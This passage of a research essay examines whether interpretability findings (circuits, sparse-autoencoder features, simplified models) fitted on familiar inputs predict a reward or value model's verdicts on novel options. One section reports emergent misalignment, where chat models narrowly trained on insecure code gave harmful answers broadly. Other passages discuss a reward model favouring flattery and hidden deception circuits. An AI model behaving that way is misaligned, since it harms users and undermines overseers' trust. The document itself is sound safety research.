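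Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. The result may not require backup circuits. An equal-weight average over all the brackets still reflects whether one kind outnumbers the other, which is enough to label every familiar string correctly. But it can't be used to apply the nested rule to the new strings, because their counts are always equal.

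On new strings, 25% of the heads that had been sign-matching on familiar strings also changed their behaviour and consistently attended more to the violations. Every new string ends with the counts equal, so a sign-matching head should attend to the positions without violations. A researcher who had labelled these heads from familiar strings would have mispredicted where they attended on new ones.

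### Predicting a rule without finding its cause

More encouragingly, heads of either type in the same study, identified only from familiar strings, were good predictors of which rule a model would follow on new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nested rule. About a third of the models that followed the nested rule had no such head, so the method missed them.

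The next table gives the predictor's AUC (chance is 0.5) when it used different kinds of information to rank models it was not fitted on. In the last column, those models also had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the fitting data.

| Information used | Held-out models | Held-out models with new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a violation-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
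| Five statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When there were enough earlier models trained on the same settings, they were enough to predict a new model's behavior without looking inside it. When the settings were unfamiliar, the earlier models were almost useless for prediction, but the new model's attention patterns still worked moderately well.

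Yet an attention pattern that predicted a rule did not always help the model follow it. When the experimenters evened out the attention, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nested rule less, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more. Sign-matching attention seems to have hindered those models from following the rule.

This finding holds when heads are classified by their behaviour on the new strings, but the predictions used heads classified on familiar strings. Under the familiar-string classification, ablating either type tended to weaken the nested rule, perhaps because a quarter of the sign-matching heads had switched. The evidence that a pattern seen on familiar strings can both predict a rule and work against it is therefore less direct than it appears.

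The general idea is consistent. Fire engines outside a building are good evidence of a fire, even though sending them away would make the fire worse. Similarly, learning the nested rule might tend to produce sign-matching heads as a side effect, even if those heads interfere with the rule. Ablation measures what a component does in one network, but the prediction relies on what tends to occur together across many networks.

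In a second experiment, an attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to new sentences, but it had no detectable causal role. The experiment used 79 language models that turned statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for a sentence such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." In 59 of the models, an early head attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, and 76% of these models followed the main-clause rule on new ones. Ablating the heads left behaviour essentially unchanged. The pattern was also a fairly weak predictor. The published figures imply that about 67% of all the models followed the main-clause rule, so always guessing that rule would have done almost as well.

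Using this approach on a real value model would be hard. Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance, had test strings that separated them, and could check hundreds of models to learn which patterns went with which rule. Their bracket models had at most about 153,000 parameters. They point out that in larger models, random variation and individual heads probably matter less, and interpretable patterns are harder to identify. Causal evidence can still be useful, since in some language-model tasks the variables confirmed by interventions better predict errors on new inputs.

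### Different circuits, one mechanism

A circuit extracted from familiar inputs will usually differ from one extracted from new inputs. The difference could mean that previously idle parts of the network have taken over, or it could come from the extraction method.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence, so after A B C D … A B C the model should produce D. Only word frequency varied, with four bands from fairly rare to very common and a mixed condition. The extraction method removes connections one at a time, as long as each removal barely changes the output.

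In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared only 37% of their combined connections, about the same as the 38% shared by two circuits extracted from the same band with fresh examples. Most of the difference was therefore not due to word frequency. Makou and colleagues think that networks can often perform the same computation by several routes, and that tiny differences in the data determine which route the extraction keeps.

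They next tested whether the connections unique to one band helped that band more than the others. They added these connections to the core shared by all five conditions and compared the gains in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the connections' own band and 73.3 points on the others. Across all five models, the gain on other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on their own band. The connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core was missing, except in the smallest model. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

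Such tests would be uninformative if they always gave this answer, so Makou and colleagues built a task that required two mechanisms. A cue at the start of each prompt determined whether a small transformer had to copy its answer from the prompt or take it from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit when the model had to use the other.

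The control also shows how a circuit can be idle in one set of tests and decisive in another. A researcher who tested only with the copying cue could disable the memorised route without harm, but changing one token would make the answer depend on that route. The Pythia results are reassuring only for a mild kind of novelty, because the rare words were in Pythia's training data and the rule for the correct answer never changed.

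### A known circuit on altered prompts

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed the structure of the prompts instead. They studied a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". According to the usual account, the circuit finds the names, suppresses the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. If so, it should fail when the prompt also says that Mary was happy, because both names then occur twice. But GPT-2 Small still favours Mary about 89% of the time.

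The next table shows the network's log probability for Mary minus its log probability for John. To test a circuit alone, the experimenters replaced the activations on every other path with averages.

| Times that Mary is named | Full model | Original circuit alone | With added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The original circuit does better than the full model on the altered prompts, but this is an artifact of how the circuit was isolated. The first study of the circuit had cut the paths from most names to the components that detect repetition, because those paths had little effect on the original prompts. Only the path from John's second mention remained, so the isolated circuit always suppressed John. In the full model, the repeated mentions of Mary also affect these components, which reduces Mary's lead.

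When Nainani and colleagues extracted new circuits for the altered prompts, they found all 26 of the original components again, with 10 extra connections when the prompt mentioned Mary twice and 20 when it mentioned her three times. The recurring components are good evidence that the network reuses them, while the extra connections show that connections with little effect on one set of prompts can matter on another. With three mentions, the original circuit ranks the names correctly but gives Mary a 96% chance against John, while the full model gives 77%. An error of that size could reverse a value model's verdict between two close options. Simplified models of a network can also diverge from it on new data.

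The researchers' analysis hadn't covered the altered prompts, but GPT-2 Small was probably trained on similar text, since ordinary text often repeats names. Training had therefore probably shaped the extra connections for such cases. The experiment doesn't show what connections would do if they had been idle throughout training.

### Keeping only the stable parts

If extraction is noisy, one remedy is to repeat it and keep the components that consistently turn up. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with 1,000 random subsamples of the examples that define a concept, such as photographs of crocodiles. In their main image experiments, each subsample drops every example with probability p = 0.6, and a component must appear in more than τ = 95% of the resulting circuits. The method then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the circuit will stay the same under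 any r changes to the set of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

Here that gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a single photograph. Larger sets of examples allow larger guarantees, but none covers the circuit's behaviour on new inputs, which has to be tested by experiment.

The certified circuit for digital watches left out neurons that responded to hands and wrists. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, certified circuits extracted from ordinary photographs reached 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for uncertified circuits and 7% for the full network. On another shifted dataset, the figures were 93%, 73% and 20%. When Anani and colleagues extracted circuits again from the shifted data, the certified ones generally overlapped more with their originals than the uncertified ones did, except on ImageNet-O, a set of unusual images.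 In GPT-2 Small, certified circuits were at least as accurate as uncertified ones, with up to 80% fewer connections.

The accuracy figures for images are less impressive than they seem, because each circuit was scored only on images of its own class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles. The gap between 94% and 7% also means that the full network and the circuit give different answers on most of these photographs. Some of what the method removed must therefore affect the full network's answer, and the stable circuit alone would predict that answer poorly. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of a model's behaviour, since it captures only part of the computation.

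## Does an explanation fitted to familiar inputs still describe the model elsewhere?

A prediction about a novel option can also fail when the value model works exactly as it did in training, because the researcher's description of the model left something out. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, x and y, and the score is

r = x + 4y.

On familiar options, x ranges evenly from −10 to 10 and y from −0.1 to 0.1. A researcher simplifies the model by keeping only x, the direction along which the hidden states vary most. This preserves 99.99% of the variance, and on these options the simplified score, r = x, is never off by more than 0.4. But for a novel option with x = 2 and y = 3, the model's score is 14 and the simplified score is 2.

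A more complete description of the model's behaviour on familiar options would have been enough to predict the 14, because y has kept its meaning and no idle circuit has become active. When a circuit that was idle on familiar options determines the output, even a perfect account of everything active on those options leads to the wrong answer.

One way to test whether a description is at fault is to substitute it for the part of the network it describes, then compare the original and simplified networks on new inputs.

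### Simplified networks for nested brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained on nested brackets. The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After `([]{}`, for example, the only correct closing bracket is `)`. They tested whether a network chose the right type of closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

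A known solution to this task uses two attention layers. The first computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second finds the most recent opening bracket at the right depth. An attention head in the second layer does this by computing a list of numbers for the current position, called its query, and comparing it with a similar list for each earlier position, called its key. Positions whose keys match the query better get more attention. The trained networks seemed to have learned something close to this solution, since the keys and queries in their second layer varied with depth.

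Friedman and colleagues simplified this second layer in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that account for most of the variation in the keys and queries. They kept the first few directions and discarded the rest.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups. They replaced each one with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention gives all of a position's attention to the single best match, whereas an ordinary head spreads some of it over other positions.

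They fitted the SVD and the clusters to 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention doesn't depend on any data.

The original networks made no errors on new strings with familiar bracket patterns and almost none on unfamiliar patterns. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, they were about 75% accurate. Simplified networks that kept only four of the 32 dimensions after SVD almost always gave the same answer as the originals on familiar patterns, but differed considerably on unfamiliar ones. Because the originals were nearly always right on the unfamiliar patterns, the simplification made them look less capable than they were. Clustering led to the same kind of error.

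The strings with familiar patterns were also short (at most 30 symbols), so length might explain part of the gap. But the simplified networks also went wrong on unfamiliar patterns of 32 symbols or fewer, so length probably isn't the main cause.

One-hot attention had the opposite fault. It matched the original models on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but was slightly more accurate than the originals on deeper strings. The originals sometimes gave most attention to the right bracket but enough to other brackets to make the answer wrong, and one-hot attention removes the attention to other brackets. A researcher who relied on it would overestimate how well the original model handles deep nesting. So there is no general rule for correcting these descriptions, such as assuming that the original model always generalises better than its simplified version.

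One of the strongest signals in the keys and queries was whether the depth was odd or even. When the simplified networks made mistakes on unfamiliar patterns, they usually attended to a position an even number of steps from the right one. SVD had apparently preserved the odd-even distinction but removed finer information about depth, which the short familiar strings rarely required.

Friedman and colleagues consider two reasons for such losses. First, the strings used to fit the SVD contained no deep nesting, so it could discard directions that matter only for deeply nested strings. Fitting it to deeper strings as well might help. Second, a network may represent a feature weakly, perhaps because the feature is rare or hard to compute, even though the feature matters on new inputs. Like y in the example above, such a feature adds little variance, so a method that keeps the directions with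 the most variance may drop it whatever data the method is fitted to.

### From brackets to computer code

The same thing happened with somewhat larger networks trained on about 200,000 Java functions to predict the next character of a program. Friedman and colleagues used SVD to simplify one attention head at a time, then compared the simplified and original networks on characters the original predicted correctly. At every level of simplification, the two networks agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go (p ≤ 0.005). The researchers found no clear gap for Java with deeper nesting, possibly because the surrounding code often shows which bracket comes next.

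The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function than for spaces and standard keywords. For repeated words, simplifying one head to 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and help copy what came next. A researcher would have had some warning here, since 75% is already poor, but would have had none from testing the four-dimensional bracket networks on familiar patterns.

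Some simplifications do carry over to new inputs. In networks that translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the simplified and original versions showed no discernible gap on new phrases containing the verb "jump", and only a small one on longer sequences. All of these networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors, as with the isolated GPT-2 circuit that was too confident about Mary.

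### What a dictionary leaves out

An SAE is also a simplified description fitted to a dataset. It reconstructs a hidden state h as ĥ and leaves an error, e = h − ĥ. For a value model with a linear read-out, the score is therefore

r = w·ĥ + w·e + b.

Attributing the reward to the SAE's features accounts for w·ĥ but omits w·e, the reconstruction error's contribution. Training the SAE makes e small on average over its training data but doesn't limit w·e on other inputs. SARM avoids this problem because it computes the reward from SAE features alone, but most reward models don't. SAEs trained on the original language model can fit these reward models badly, as in the formatting study.

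An SAE can miss an important concept even when its average error looks acceptable. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compares two SAEs of the same size fitted to one layer of a small chat model. Each was trained on 400 million tokens, one on web text and the other on chatbot conversations. On conversations, the web-text SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations and the chat SAE explained 81%, which doesn't seem a large difference.

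Kissane and colleagues then looked at the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to reconstruct this direction better than a single feature of the chat SAE did. Removing the direction of the closest chat feature from the model was also more effective at stopping refusals than removing that of the closest web-text feature. The web-text feature seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, including words like "bomb". The researchers suggest that harmful requests are too rare in web text for the SAE to learn a feature for them.

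The SAE's training data mattered more than which version of the model the activations came from. An SAE trained on conversations, with activations from the model before chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE trained on the chat model's activations. The study covered one small model and trained one SAE for each combination of model and dataset, so the size of the effect could well differ elsewhere.

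*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs fail on new combinations of concepts even when the direction representing each concept stays the same. The researchers generated artificial activations by adding up known concept directions, and withheld some combinations from the SAEs' training data. A method given the true directions still correctly identified whether a given concept was strongly present in about 97% of the new cases, even with 10,000 concepts. The SAEs did much worse, mainly because the directions in their dictionaries were wrong, and more training data did not close the gap.

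Nobody can run quite the same test on a language model, because its true concept directions are unknown. Barin-Pacela and colleagues add that no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural text. In real networks, information that is easy to read from the activations may still be hard to recover from an SAE. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that, on a set of photographs, a linear classifier using the original representation reached an F1 score of 0.998 (1 is perfect), while combinations of SAE features reached at most 0.897. The classifier had the advantage of labelled training examples.

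Even when a dictionary contains a feature that works on new inputs, researchers may pick a different one. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features in the language model Gemma 2 that show whether a question can be answered from the information given. The best ones reached about 80% accuracy on the dataset used to select them, but their accuracy on other datasets varied widely. The same dictionary contained features that worked well on several of those other datasets, but the search on the original dataset had not selected them. Combining more of the selected features improved accuracy on familiar kinds of questions but not on new ones.

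### The same data can give different features

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in those weights. They matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, 30% were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features per SAE, 42% were shared. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

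Many of the unshared features were clearly interpretable, so a single SAE probably misses some features that researchers could understand. The overlap was greater with smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older type of SAE.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Removing features that almost never reappeared affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing features that almost always did, even when the researchers removed four times as many of the unstable ones to allow for their lower activity. Most of the unstable features responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words.

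Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared in another SAE, together they spanned much the same part of the activation space in each. The SAEs seem to divide the same information in different ways, which is less worrying than if each had found different information. For a value model, though, an effect that is small on average could still be large on some options. The unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not test them on a new kind of text where they might be more active.

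Good reconstruction also doesn't show that an SAE's features have stopped changing as training data increases. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was already fairly close to the reference at 5 million tokens. But for one type of SAE on Gemma 2, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million.

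### Adapting the dictionary to new inputs

If an old dictionary fits new activations badly, researchers can refit it. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that a change of input rotates the set of directions in which activations are largest, while the dictionary still points mainly along the old ones. They measure the mismatch as

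Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖,

where each Π is the projection onto one set of directions. They also prove that the extra activation the dictionary misses, compared with the best set of directions of the same size, grows roughly with Δ².

Suppose new activations vary in two dimensions, with an average squared size of 9 along one direction and 1 at right angles to it. If the dictionary can cover only one direction, the best choice is the first, which leaves an average squared error of 1. A direction 30 degrees away from it leaves 9·sin² 30° + 1·cos² 30° = 3, which is 2 more than the best choice. At 60 degrees, the extra error is 6.

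The method first rotates the dictionary onto the new directions, then adjusts each feature's direction to reconstruct the new activations. It uses about 2,048 unlabeled activations. On the two smaller models it takes less than three seconds, compared with 39 minutes to four hours for training a new dictionary. The table shows results on HaluEval, a set of prompts that tend to induce false statements. Transcoders are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The removal effect is a scaled measure of how much removing the 32 most important features changes the model's output, and higher is better. The change in loss measures how much replacing the real activations with the reconstruction changes the model's predictions, and it should be near zero.

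| Model and dictionary | Removal effect, old | Removal effect, adapted | Change in loss, old | Change in loss, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, transcoder | 0.737 | 0.963 | 0.0473 | 0.0014 |
| GPT-2 Small, SAE | 1.134 | 1.303 | 0.0406 | 0.0017 |
| Pythia 1.4B, transcoder | 1.021 | 1.693 | 0.0354 | 0.0276 |
| Pythia 1.4B, SAE | 1.425 | 1.885 | 0.0252 | 0.0163 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.0652 | 0.0602 |

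The gains are large for GPT-2 and very small for Llama, the largest model. The rotation alone can't account for them. When Lim and colleagues applied only the rotation to the GPT-2 transcoder, Δ fell to zero but the removal effect dropped from 0.74 to 0.44.

Adapting the dictionary can reverse an attribution. For a prompt that GPT-2 continued with "American", Lim and colleagues measured how far three features favoured nationalities over other words. The total was −0.55 with the old dictionary and +1.39 with the adapted one, although the features' activations were identical. This is only one prompt, but a researcher using the old dictionary would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

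The method doesn't change the encoder, so the same features activate as before. It can't add a feature for something the old SAE never captured, and a feature whose direction has changed may need a new label. It also requires a sample of the new inputs, which researchers won't have for options that nobody has described yet.

### Does the stand-in share the original's mechanism?

Researchers often study a more readable stand-in for a network, such as one rebuilt from SAE features. Two networks can give the same outputs by different internal methods, so the stand-in and the original may have different circuits. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the stand-in, either network could still have one.

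The survey suggests testing the stand-in against the original with interchange interventions. A researcher patches a feature in the stand-in, makes the corresponding change in the original, and checks whether the outputs change in the same way. Researchers could also train the stand-in to pass these tests. The tests are stricter than matching outputs, but a stand-in could still pass on familiar inputs and fail elsewhere. The survey also proposes looking for a mathematical limit on how far the two computations can differ for a given quality of reconstruction. For novel options, this limit would have to hold outside the data used to measure the reconstruction.

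### Finding a feature and failing to find one

These problems affect positive and negative findings about a value model differently. Suppose a researcher removes a feature labeled "flattery" from a reward model's hidden state, and the score of a flattering reply falls by the predicted amount. The change occurred in the reward model itself, so the feature affected the verdict even if the SAE missed half of the model's other features. The finding covers only the replies tested, and the label may still be wrong.

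Failing to find a feature for flattery is strong evidence that the model lacks one only if the search was likely to find it. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has such a feature. If the search would find an existing feature 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5%. If it would find one only 60% of the time, the chance is still about 29%.

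Researchers rarely know this detection rate. They could estimate it by training reward models to favour flattery and counting how often the same search finds the flattery feature. Repeating the search with several SAEs would also find some features that a single SAE misses by chance. It would help much less with features that are rare in the SAEs' shared training data, as harmful requests are in web text.

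## Why might the same features carry over to new combinations?

An estate agent who has valued small city flats and large country houses can usually put a sensible price on a large city flat. The agent knows how size and location each affect the price, and assumes that both effects still hold. A value model might work the same way. Suppose it has a compositional representation, which encodes each part of an option the same way whatever the other parts are, and always combines the parts by the same rule. Its verdict on a new combination then follows from its verdicts on familiar ones, and researchers who have worked out the features and the rule can predict it.

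This is probably the best reply to the worries that features may stop occurring together, change meaning or be displaced by circuits that were inactive in training. It applies only to new combinations of familiar parts, so it doesn't cover the sixty-bedroom house or the houseboat. But no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so many of the novel options a reward model scores may be such combinations. Brown and Young's maze agents, whose choices between new objects mostly fitted a single ranking, provide some support for the reply.

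### Two drugs

Suppose a value model scores treatment plans, and its training data contain three of them: no drugs (worth 0), drug A alone (worth 2) and drug B alone (worth 3). Let a be 1 if the patient takes A and 0 otherwise, and let b do the same for B. Every score of the form

r = 2a + 3b + k·ab

fits the data, because ab is zero in all three plans.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0 | 3 |
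| With A | 2 | 5 + k |

If value is additive, k is 0 and taking both drugs is worth 5. If the drugs interact badly, with k = −6, taking both is worth −1, which is worse than no treatment. More data on the three familiar plans wouldn't help to choose between these answers. Interventions on those plans' features wouldn't help either, because removing the feature for A from the plan with A alone lowers the score by 2 whatever k is.

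A trained model will still give the fourth plan some score. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) proved that simple models with fixed compositional features, which learn only a linear read-out, score an option by adding one value for each of its parts and one for each combination of those parts that occurred in training. Since A and B never occurred together, such a model can only add the value of A to the value of B and cannot account for an interaction of −6.

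The model may not score the fourth plan at 5 either. It will if its only features are "A", "no A", "B" and "no B". But suppose it also has a feature for each whole plan, encoded as strongly as the others. If the weights start at zero, training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the three known plans. With these weights, the model scores the fourth plan at 15/7, or about 2.1, because part of drug A's benefit is assigned to the feature for "A without B", which is inactive when the patient takes both. The model therefore ranks taking both drugs below taking B alone, although each drug was only beneficial in the training data.

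Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. For one family of addition tasks, they show that the model's answers on new pairs are the correct sums multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here p is the number of values that the training data pair with everything else, and S measures how strongly the representation encodes single parts (0.5 if it doesn't encode pairs). With S = 0.4, the model's answers are two-thirds of the correct sums for p = 1 and 86% for p = 3. Image networks that had to add the values of two pictures also gave answers that were too small, and more varied training pairs reduced the error. If every new answer shrinks by the same factor, the new pairs keep their order, but their rank against familiar ones can change, as it does with the drugs.

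### What a guarantee would take

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, give conditions under which a model must be right about new combinations. They write the function that the model has to learn as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where each φ processes one part and C is the rule that combines the results. Leaving aside some technical assumptions, a model that fits the training data perfectly is also right about every new combination if:

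- the model uses the same rule C as the true function;
- every value of each part occurs somewhere in the training data;
- the training data vary enough to reveal what each part contributes once C has combined it with the others.

The drug example meets the second condition but shows how much depends on the first. Let the parts contribute x = 2a and y = 3b. The rule C(x, y) = x + y scores the two drugs together at 5, while C(x, y) = x + y − xy scores them at −1. Both rules use the same contribution from each drug and agree on all the training data. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the developers know C in advance.

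Wiedemer and colleagues tested the conditions with pictures of two coloured shapes, one of which could partly cover the other. A network had to draw each picture from a list of the shapes' properties. In most of the training sets, only one shape varied freely at a time. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect pictures and 0 for pictures no better than always drawing the average one.

| Network and training data | Familiar combinations | All combinations |
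|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Rule built in | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Rule built in, some positions missing | 0.954 | 0.895 |
| Rule built in, shapes always close together | – | 0.589 |

The ordinary network did almost as well as the others on familiar combinations, so testing only those would not have revealed its errors on new ones. When some positions were missing from training, the errors occurred at exactly those positions. Another version did not meet the third condition and still reached 0.979, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Reward models are more like the ordinary network because they have no built-in rule for combining the features of a reply.

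Later theory requires less advance knowledge of the rule. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) allows the parts to interact, provided that the interaction is a simple polynomial. Its theorem concerns functions that generate data such as images, but similar algebra works for a score. Suppose two drugs are given in doses x and y, each between 0 and 1, and the true value of the combination is 2x + 3y − 6xy. The training data include every dose of each drug, but at least one of the two doses is always 0.1 or less. At x = 1 and y = 0.1, the interaction lowers the value by 0.6, which is enough to work out that the coefficient of xy is −6 and predict a value of −1 for two full doses.

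Any error in measuring that 0.6 would be ten times as large at full doses. The assumption that the interaction is simple matters even more. If the true interaction were −6x²y², it would lower the value by only 0.06 at the same point. A researcher who assumed a simple product would infer k = −0.6 and predict a value of 4.4 for two full doses, but the true value would still be −1.

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann show in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) that data on one drug at a time can sometimes be enough to predict the effect of a combination. In a simple case of their model, a patient's response is g(β·x + noise), where x lists the doses, β gives their weights and g is a curve. Because the noise is added before g is applied, some patients on one drug happen to reach levels that others would reach only on both. The spread of responses therefore reveals the shape of g beyond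 the average effect of one drug. The proof requires the response to always rise or always fall as the noise increases, and it fails if the noise is added after g, as most statistical models assume. A trained value model gives an option the same score every time, so the useful variation would have to come from the human judgments it learned from, and it isn't clear that the noise in those judgments has the form the proof requires.

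A model might also learn an interaction from a similar case. In an example from *Learning by Analogy* (2025), a model can handle "peacock eating rice" if it has already learned how a bird and rice interact from "chicken eating rice". A value model that had learned to penalise one pair of sedatives might likewise penalise another. But *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) warns that a new prompt can bring familiar parts together at new interfaces, where knowing each part is not enough because the parts have to satisfy several constraints at once.

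### How compositional are trained networks?

Theorists have also worked in the other direction, from successful generalisation to what it implies about the network. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider linear classifiers that detect concepts from a network's representation of an image. The classifiers learn from some combinations of concepts and then have to recognise all the others. They must also give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they learned from. For concepts with two values and standard training, Uselis and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the representation is a sum of one vector per concept,

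z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K,

and changing one concept moves z at right angles to the change from any other.

Representations in real networks are partly sums of this kind. In several families of pretrained image models, such sums explained about 40% to 60% of the relevant variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average similarity between directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 is a right angle. Models whose representations were closer to a sum also recognised new combinations more accurately. This is encouraging, but around half of the variation depended on something other than the separate concepts.

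*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that when the representation does have this form, two combinations per concept value can be enough to train classifiers that work on all the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means training on 20 of the 100 combinations.

### Features that respond to pictures and other languages

The best-known evidence for stable features comes from Anthropic's language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which first appeared in 2024, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They describe features for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium and immunology, among others. Such features responded to a thing's name in many languages and to pictures of it, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

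This is a success for the SAEs, whose features kept their meaning on images even though their training data had none. It is weaker evidence about the network itself, because Claude 3 Sonnet had been trained to read images as well as text.

Other studies found that networks share circuits, as well as single features, across languages. Willison (2025) summarises a later Anthropic study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found that in two 8-billion-parameter models, removing only the features that several languages shared reduced a classifier for grammatical concepts, such as number and tense, to almost chance performance in every language.

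Languages share only part of the network. According to *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), models process equivalent questions through shared circuits, then convert the result into a particular language in the final layers. Changing a few language features in those layers changed the language of the answer. The models had also been trained on plenty of text in each language, so these results don't show how a feature behaves on input that is new to the network.

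### Narrow training, broad effects

Some experiments on retraining come closer to that question. In 2025, researchers reported that training a chat model on one narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after such training. The feature that most strongly controlled the effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models reduced them.

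In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction from one retrained model and removed it from others trained on different data. This also made those models less harmful.

These are good examples of a feature having the same effect far outside the narrow training data. The researchers already knew about the harmful answers elsewhere and were looking for the cause, which is easier than predicting them, but someone who had first noticed that insecure code strengthened the "questionable character" feature might have done so. The results also suggest that stable features have a drawback as well as a benefit in a value model, because a small flaw in its preference data could change its verdicts on a huge range of options if those verdicts all depend on one shared feature.

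Shared features can also spread improvements from one task to others. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same language models on identical data, some to imitate written solutions and others by reinforcement learning. For the smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a test of common sense from 20.1% to 50.5%, while imitation left it at 19.6%. Most features were common to the original and retrained models. From questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right, the researchers identified the features that were more active after reinforcement learning in every task. Disabling these few features made the reinforcement-trained model worse at several tasks, and amplifying them improved the original model.

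### Would different minds find the same concepts?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a more general reason to expect features to carry over. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its effect on a piston depends on little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. The other details hardly affect anything at a distance. Wentworth thinks much of the world is like this, so any mind that predicts it efficiently will arrive at similar summaries. If he is right, a value model's features depend more on the structure of the world than on accidents of training, and they should still make sense in new combinations.

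Wentworth and David Lorell have proved theorems that make part of the idea precise. Divide some observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A summary of them is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows the summary, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the summary, and so is X₂ alone.

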